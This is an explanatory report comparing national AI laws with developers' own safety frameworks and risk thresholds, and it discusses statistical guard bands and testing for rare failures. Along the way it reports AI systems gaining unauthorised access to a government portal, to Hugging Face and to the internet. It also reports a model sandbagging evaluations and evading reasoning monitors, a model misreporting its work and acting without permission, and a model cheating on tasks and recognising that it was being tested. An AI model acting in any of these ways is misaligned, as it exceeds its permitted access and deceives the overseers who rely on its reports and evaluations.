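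On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the main terms reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and the reported terms do not include a risk threshold.

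### Australia, Britain, South Korea and China

Australia announced mandatory rules for frontier developers on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal in June. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) lists six duties. Developers will have to keep models secure, manage serious risks, submit models to independent evaluation, report major incidents quickly, publish a safety framework and update their practices as standards change. A new regulator will be able to impose penalties. The government had not published a bill when it announced the rules. It expects to legislate in early 2027 and has not yet settled any thresholds.

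The UK has no statute on frontier AI, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 did not list a bill for one. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but developers give it access voluntarily.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Article 32 covers systems above a compute threshold, which the government's decree sets at 10^26 operations, the same threshold the American states use. The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The Act does not define an acceptable level of risk. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

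China does use numerical limits, although for a different kind of risk. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, sets detailed criteria for this assessment. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. Both documents are formally recommendations, but a company that fails the tests may struggle to register.

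A Chinese company can set itself a stricter constraint than the legal limit, such as 98% acceptable answers, because a tester can ask a model thousands of questions and count the bad answers. The test mainly covers content that the state prohibits, including political content, so a model that passes could still be capable of helping with a cyberattack.

### Do these laws mostly enforce self-set thresholds?

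The claim is largely right that developers write the thresholds for catastrophic risks from general-purpose models. They do so under all three state laws and under the EU's Code. The claim is less accurate about enforcement. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in December 2026. The EU was enforcing the Act itself, and a company that breaks a promise under the voluntary Code can be fined only if it has also broken the Act.

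The clearest exceptions are the EU's bans and China's content tests, because a public body sets the rule and the company can't relax it. Laws for particular uses of AI can also be much stricter than those for general-purpose models, as the EU's rules on driverless vehicles show. The Commission's power to order safeguards or a recall is a partial exception, because the Commission could replace a developer's judgement with its own, but only after investigating a particular model.

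| Law or agreement | Status in December 2026 | Ceiling on risk | Who sets the threshold | Who sees it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, banned practices | In force | Bans certain uses | Legislature | Everyone | Yes |
| EU, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Remaining risk must be "acceptable"; no figure | Provider, though authorities can overrule it | Authorities, on request | Yes, once it applies |
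| EU, models with systemic risk | In force | None in advance | Developer, though the Commission can demand more | AI Office; the public may see a summary | The Act is; the Code is voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | In force | None | Developer | Public, with redactions | Yes, including the developer's own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | None since the 2026 amendment | Developer | Public, with redactions | Yes, including the developer's own framework |
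| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework and audits from January 2028 | None | Developer | Public and auditor | Yes, including the developer's own framework |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force, with a grace period for fines | None | Operator | Science ministry receives the results | Yes, but only the duty to manage risk |
| China, generative AI rules | In force | Figures for prohibited content | State standards body | Everyone | The standard is formally a recommendation |
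| Australia | Announced, with no bill yet | Not settled | Not settled | Framework to be public | Planned |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | None reported | Company | Not settled | No |

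## What limits have AI developers set for themselves, and have they held?

AI laws mostly leave developers to set the thresholds for catastrophic risk, so much depends on what those thresholds are and whether developers keep to them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on new models to meet their own safety standards. They also changed some of those standards, and Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

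### What the frameworks measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), apparently still the current edition in early December 2026, covers three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". The table summarises them.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice with basic technical training to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
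| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

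OpenAI's own rules require safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt its further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gives no figure for likelihood. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 edition, argues that the document commits OpenAI to little, because its sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

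OpenAI also decides for itself whether to release a model or strengthen its safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team behind this work, but OpenAI said the team remained.

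Other developers also base their limits mainly on a model's capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set "critical capability levels" that trigger a review of safeguards before release. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model's risk depended on how much it would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta would hold back a high-risk model and stop developing a critical-risk one until it had reduced the risk.

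xAI's 2025 framework was unusual in setting numerical limits. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. The first figure is as strict as China's test of refusals. Both figures limit how a model behaves on a test, and neither limits the probability of a catastrophe.

### How twelve frameworks scored

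Most frameworks are too vague for an outsider to predict what the company will do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them for the research organisation SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in other industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

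Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting each other's practices.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
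| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap was widest for governance, where companies could take ideas from older industries. Only Anthropic described a post similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Even the best practices for analysing risk scored poorly, possibly because nobody has worked out how to do this well for frontier AI.

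Every company scored below 25% on defining its *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk it would accept. Companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" in their frameworks without explaining how to measure them. A company that doesn't state its tolerance still sets one in practice when it decides which safeguards are good enough, but outsiders can't easily challenge that choice or notice if the company later accepts more risk. By contrast, anyone would notice if HSE changed its numerical boundaries.

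Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. It was often unclear who had the final say. Most frameworks had almost no process for finding unforeseen risks.

These scores have limits. The study measured what companies wrote down, so a company with careful staff and a short document could score badly. It mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scorers had to use judgement. The criteria follow an earlier proposal led by one of the study's authors. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

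A high score also doesn't mean a commitment will last. Anthropic had the best score in 2025, but in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's top cybersecurity threshold, Critical, had its first real test in August 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached that threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and started monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent.

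OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason. In July, agents in one of its hacking evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks and postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. The threshold was only part of the reason for these expensive measures.

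OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. Its framework calls for a halt to development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but in early August OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. A framework with such thresholds should also cover what to do while the company can't yet tell whether a model has reached one.

The confirmation came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. In another test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system.

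In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after first saying that Astra might be Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to expand this access so that more people could use the model to defend their systems.

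There was evidence that the safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests based on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

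But Astra still failed to refuse about 1 in 12 of the requests meant to trick it, so OpenAI relied on other protections to catch many of them. One of these protections, monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, had become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI noted that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide its behaviour.

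The threshold clearly affected the release, since OpenAI spent several weeks strengthening its safeguards and restricted Astra's most dangerous functions. It is much harder to tell whether the remaining risk was low enough, because OpenAI had never said what level would be too high. OpenAI also wrote the standard, gathered much of the evidence and decided that the model had passed.

### The model that OpenAI held back

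In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

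An OpenAI vice-president later gave British MPs a slightly different account. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, he said that the model didn't refuse enough and that its *alignment*, or how well it behaves as people intend, hadn't improved enough. He offered the decision as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously.

None of these problems counts as a High or Critical capability under the 2025 framework, which lists deception as a subject needing more research and treats alignment as a safeguard for highly capable models. OpenAI therefore released a model that had crossed its highest cybersecurity threshold, but held back another because of behaviour that no capability threshold covered. Its internal tests seem to have mattered more than its published thresholds in this case.

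The tests changed OpenAI's plans, but the decision may have been fairly easy. OpenAI already had a new flagship model on the market, and it hoped to use the same base model for further training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model, since people don't want to pay for an assistant that misreports its work.

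A security failure in the same month led OpenAI to make a more disruptive decision. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, says OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI again acted even though no model had crossed a capability threshold.

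Since then, OpenAI has added checks that apply whether or not a model reaches a new threshold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI has also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. It has begun writing safety cases for training, although it called the full version an aspiration when it published its first guidelines in September.

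### How companies changed their limits

A developer that sets thresholds for capabilities that don't exist yet will probably have to revise those thresholds. A revision is more worrying if it loosens a limit just as the limit is about to constrain the developer.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The April 2025 edition kept only the top two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the lower levels helped people compare models and think about how danger was increasing, though it concedes that they had little practical effect, since almost any good model would be at least Medium. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the two remaining levels correspond to specific duties.

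The same revision removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would manage that risk through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These changes look more like an attempt to simplify the framework than to get a particular model released, but they meant that a model's ability to persuade people could no longer trigger a threshold.

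#### Relaxing when rivals do

In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the overall risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

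The reasoning is that if a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, one company's restrictions may do little to protect the public. But this makes a company's limits depend on its least careful competitor. Suppose one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, and two others respond by relaxing theirs while remaining slightly stricter. A fourth could then cite all three to justify relaxing its own. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors. They warned that standards could weaken across the industry.

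British employers can also relax a stricter standard to the level of good practice, but the Health and Safety Executive decides what that level is, so one careless firm can't lower it for everyone else. AI developers' standards have no equivalent protection. OpenAI's main announcements of Astra's release did not cite its clause on relaxing requirements because of a rival, so there is no sign that it did so for that model.

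#### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic promised in 2023 that it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It applied ASL-3 protections for the first time in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, a model that might be able to help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's policy no longer contained the promise.

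Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. That policy still lacked the detailed tests for early warning signs that the company had promised in 2023. The revision came months before Claude Opus 4, which makes it less likely that Anthropic changed the rule just to release that model. But the revision let the company release an ASL-3 model with less preparation for the next level than it had first promised.

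The February 2026 change was more important. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this condition is that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may overtake it.

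In a November post quoted by the news site Common Dreams, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The February change is the strongest example among these revisions of a company changing a limit to suit its plans. The old pledge was valuable as a constraint because it applied regardless of what competitors were doing. The new one allows Anthropic to continue in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is likely to be greatest.

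#### OpenAI's promised rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise its framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, and because it was tightening its standards more broadly as models became more capable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident was not the only cause.

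OpenAI's framework needs new thresholds because Critical is its highest level for cybersecurity, so a model much more dangerous than Astra would receive the same label. But rewriting the rules immediately after crossing the top threshold also gives OpenAI a chance to make them easier to meet. Its interim changes have made its practices stricter so far, but they do not show how strict the new thresholds will be.

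#### Separate documents for the law

Some companies now have one framework for legal compliance and another for their own use. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet legal requirements, including those in California and the EU. The company said that its Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing severe risks and included practices that go beyond the law.

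Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi objects that this means one submission for the law and a different one "for real". Developers have ordinary reasons to keep a legal document separate, such as using the statute's terms. But if a developer makes a stricter promise only in its voluntary policy, California may not be able to enforce that promise as part of the developer's legal framework.

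### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Amodei announced that the company had chosen to postpone pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had planned to start in November and would now start in January.

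Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and needed time to protect those models from theft and improve their alignment. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

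A six-week delay is substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so it is better evidence of restraint than a promise about a future model. The delay could extend beyond January if Anthropic doesn't make enough progress, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). But Anthropic itself decides how much progress is enough and when to end the delay.

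Outside evaluators could help check such decisions. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. According to thezvi, the companies have given evaluators some access but less than they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it can use a newly trained frontier model to help develop a more advanced one. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their successors. The wait gives staff some time to find problems before the new model influences the next one, but they would probably miss a flaw that appears only after months of use.

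Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that its chief executive, Amodei, suggested the law might require, although a company's own limits are usually stricter than legal ones. Competition probably explains most of the difference. A company that waits 90 days by itself gives its rivals time to catch up or move ahead, whereas a law would make them wait too. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called even the waits Amodei proposed "too fast".

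## How far below the legal limit should an internal constraint sit?

Network Rail's alcohol constraint is a little over a third of the legal limit, and several nuclear plants limit their workers to half the legal radiation dose. AI developers would need much larger margins if they faced a numerical ceiling on catastrophic risk, because they would have to share the ceiling and each would know its own risk only roughly. Depending on how good its estimates were, a developer might have to aim for a risk 30 or even 200 times lower than the ceiling.

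### Sharing the ceiling

Suppose the law capped the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, and five developers shared this limit equally. Each could then impose a risk of at most 2 in 100,000 a year. Radiation regulators similarly hold each nuclear site to a fraction of the public dose limit.

Adding up the developers' risks is cautious, because the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances, even if all five models have the same flaw. But the sum leaves out risks that arise only when someone combines models, for example by finding a weakness with one and writing the attack with another. An equal split also leaves no room for newcomers. If a sixth developer joined, each share would fall to about 1.7 in 100,000, and the other five would have to tighten their constraints. A regulator could deal with both problems by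 keeping part of the ceiling in reserve.

Each developer would then have to divide its share among different dangers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the maximum acceptable risk as a budget. A company that wanted to improve its model's coding could allot more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks, leaving less for other dangers.

American rules for rocket launches have used both separate and combined limits, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung describe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They now set a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is close to the old total of 90 in a million. A combined limit lets the operator accept more risk from debris if the risk from toxic release is low, but the operator has to estimate all three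 risks before it knows whether it complies.

Risk also adds up over time. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year allows a total risk of about 0.3% over 30 years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a scenario with a much looser monthly ceiling and a development deadline, which together guarantee only that the total probability of catastrophe stays below 77.2%. A risk budget for the whole period would limit the total directly.

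### A guard band for uncertain estimates

A developer can't aim for exactly 2 in 100,000, because its estimate of the risk may be too low. Laboratories that test products against a limit have the same problem. Suppose the law allows 10 micrograms of lead in a litre of water, and a laboratory's readings can be off by 1 microgram. A sample that reads 9.5 may contain 10.5, so a careful laboratory passes only samples that read 9 or less. The range between 9 and 10 is called a *guard band*.

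Errors in risk estimates tend to multiply. An analyst might multiply the number of people who would attempt an attack by the chance that each succeeds, so if either figure is three times too low, the result is too. Analysts often assume that such estimates are *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. About two-thirds of estimates then fall within a factor of three of the true risk if the standard deviation of their base-10 logarithms is 0.5, and within a factor of ten if it is 1.

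For 95% confidence, the estimate has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the developer's share. If s is the standard deviation in powers of ten, then:

Highest acceptable estimate = share ÷ 10^(1.645 × s)

| Error in the estimate (s) | Divide the share by | Highest acceptable estimate, per year | Distance below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 in 100,000 | 5 times |
| Half a power of ten | 6.6 | about 3 in a million | 33 times |
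| A full power of ten | 44 | about 4.5 in ten million | 220 times |

The 95% figure means that a developer whose true risk was 2 in 100,000 or more would get an estimate this low at most 5% of the time.

A developer with better estimates could use a looser constraint. This gives developers a good reason to invest in measurement, but also a reason to exaggerate how precise their measurements are. If a developer claimed an error of half a power of ten when the real error was a full power, a true risk of 2 in 100,000 would pass about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

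The calculation also assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Banks' records suggest that a firm's estimates may tend to be too low when low estimates save it money. If a developer's estimates were typically a third of the true risk, its target would have to fall from 3 in a million to 1 in a million. The developer must also report every estimate it makes. If it made three independent estimates and reported only the lowest, a risk of 2 in 100,000 would pass up to 14% of the time. If all five developers used the same faulty method, their estimates could all be too low, and their combined risk could far exceed the ceiling.

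The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin for errors in assessment but says only that it must be "appropriate". A formula like this one would let the AI Office ask a developer what error it had assumed and why.

### How good are the estimates?

Assuming an error of only half an order of magnitude is probably optimistic for AI. If an analyst multiplies four independent factors, the result is uncertain by half an order of magnitude when each factor is uncertain by a quarter of one, and by a full order of magnitude when each is uncertain by half. An estimate of catastrophic risk may need more than four factors, and most of them are hard to measure.

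#### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on any single factor. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

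Only 5.2% of the people with AI (4 of 77) and 6.6% of those without it (5 of 76) finished the core tasks. These were too few successes for a strong direct comparison, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have reduced the novices' chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

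This interval is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.14 powers of ten, which is much more precise than the worked example requires. A developer also needs to know the *baseline*, the risk that would exist without its model. Suppose novices would carry out a biological attack with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year without AI, and that this probability rises in proportion to their success in the laboratory. AI would then add 0.42 in 100,000, or 1.62 in 100,000 at the top of the interval, both within the developer's share of 2 in 100,000. If the baseline were 1 in 10,000, AI would add 4.2 or 16.2 in 100,000, both over the share. The result depends more on the baseline, which the trial could not measure, than on the effect of AI.

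*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers also measure added risk against different baselines. A company could compare its model with a world without AI or with one in which its rivals' models are already available. It is unclear whether to count the risk expected from rivals' future models. Koessler and colleagues warn that doing so could lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects its competitors to do the same.

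The trial is also out of date, because newer models may help novices more and people are getting better at using them. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the results can't show how likely a novice is to complete a real project.

#### Three answers for one model

METR (2026) had even more trouble measuring the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got a different result for each way of treating these attempts:

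| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest because of a choice about scoring. Running more tests under one scoring rule would narrow that rule's interval without showing which rule was right, so a guard band based on any one interval would be too small.

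The time horizon measures capability, and a developer would still have to translate it into risk. Even without a reliable time horizon for Sol, METR judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable for a model that METR believed was well short of the threshold, but it would be much harder to make the same judgement about a model close to it.

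### Testing for rare failures

When failures are easy to recognise and count, a developer can run tests instead of relying on a risk model. The method is much the same as for a driverless vehicle's test hours. If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, this must be 5% or less:

0.9999^n ≤ 0.05, so n is about 30,000.

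The system has to pass all of these tests. If it fails once, the developer needs about 47,000 tests in total. To show a rate below 2 in 100,000, one developer's share in the example, the developer needs about 150,000 tests without a failure.

A developer can put 30,000 questions to a language model quite cheaply, but it is harder to convert the resulting failure rate per question into an annual risk of catastrophe. If people made a million dangerous requests a year, a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would answer about 100 of them, and someone would still have to estimate how many of those answers would lead to serious harm.

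The formula also requires the tests to be independent. Suppose a developer writes 300 dangerous requests and rewords each one 100 times. If the model always treats the different wordings of a request alike, the 30,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300, which is enough to show that the failure rate is below 1% but not that it is below 0.01%.

Attackers make the calculation even less reliable because they choose their questions and learn from failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose first 100 phishing attempts fail and who uses what they learned to design the next one. A calculation that treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. A weakness that affects 1 in a million random requests may be harmless until someone finds it and posts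 it online, after which people can trigger it every time.

The model may also behave differently during tests. METR found that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 30,000 successes are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

### A certificate for a narrow task

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage way to certify AI systems against a numerical limit. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and, with the developer's input, the range of conditions in which the system must work. In the second, the developer tests the system statistically, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the limit. The developer must repeat the test after any material update.

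The test doesn't require access to the inside of the model. For an emergency braking system, the developer would take an image in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian and make many slightly altered copies, for example by adding glare or the effect of a scratched lens. For each copy, it would record how confident the system was in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically adjusted to follow one, the developer can calculate the chance that the system would choose a wrong answer. It would then average these chances over many images and add an allowance for sampling error.

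The bell curve lets the developer estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in the sample. But this only works if the curve still fits at its extreme end, and the evidence for that is limited. In one check that Levy and Perl cite, the method estimated that a system would withstand small typing errors 94.44% of the time, when the true figure was 94.61%. The error of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 17 times as large as a limit of 1 in 10,000.

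The allowance for sampling error can also require an impractical amount of data. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average may be from the true average, and acknowledge that it is very conservative. Applying it directly to a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence requires about 150 million images, even if the estimated failure rate is zero for every image. The aviation figure of one in a billion, which they use in their braking example, would require more than 2 billion billion images at 99% confidence. They present the example as a proof of concept, and a developer would need a less conservative formula to meet such a limit.

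Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside the agreed range, and acknowledge that the bell curve often doesn't fit language models when the text contains typing errors. Their scheme is therefore best suited to systems that have a narrow task and are unlikely to be attacked, such as a braking system or a medical scanner. For these, a regulator could set a statutory limit and the developer could calculate its own constraint below it. The scheme doesn't cover malicious users or unforeseen behaviour, which are the main fears about frontier models.

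### Risk budgets inside one system

Levy and Perl also divide the failure limit for the braking system among glare, scratches and electronic noise. They weight each one by how often the vehicle will encounter it, so a rare condition can have a higher failure rate than a constant one. Engineers can then see which part of the system uses most of the limit.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide a system's risk budget among its data, hardware and model, and monitor it after release. They define risk as expected harm, the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose the three budgets are 3, 2 and 5 units, for a total of 10. A system that uses 4, 1 and 2 units has a total risk of 7 but still needs correction, because the risk from its data exceeds the data budget. The component budgets work much like dose constraints, which can stop one source from using up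 a shared limit.

Nobody can observe how much risk comes from each component, so CENTRY predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings, detects deviations from the prediction, and infers which component is probably responsible. It can then restrict the system's data, computing power or model. Banerjee and Raju describe the three-way split as a practical way to allocate risk, not as a claim about separate causes. Their guarantee that a system will stay within its budgets depends on the inferred ratings being well calibrated to the true risk, and a regulator would most need to check that calibration. Even if its risk figures were wrong, CENTRY could still help detect changes in a system's behavior.

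### Working without a reliable number

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, with a risk model that maps how an AI system could cause harm. Campos and colleagues develop this idea by pairing each capability threshold with a required level of protection. In their fictional example, a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking problems must have a certain level of security to keep the annual chance of damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. An outsider could check the model's score and its security far more easily than the chance of damage.

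The uncertainty remains because the developer still relies on its risk model to choose the 60%. But it can make that choice before it has a finished AI model waiting for release, and others can examine its reasoning. The developer also has to revisit the threshold when circumstances change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that capability thresholds often leave out factors such as who the likely attackers are, so the same score could mean more risk a year later.

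Developers can also describe the limit in words, as they already do, but the words can be too vague to settle a disagreement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies the right concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. Two honest people could disagree about whether the biology trial's estimated increase of 1.42 times is meaningful. For harms whose severity is hard to measure, Campos and colleagues suggest describing the harm in words but giving its likelihood as a number, such as a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

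Developers can also ask experts to estimate risks that can't be measured directly. Touzet and colleagues recommend choosing a varied panel, training its members to judge their own uncertainty, and using a formal procedure such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about each step of an attack, so that no one expert can easily sway the final estimate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes combining such estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives.

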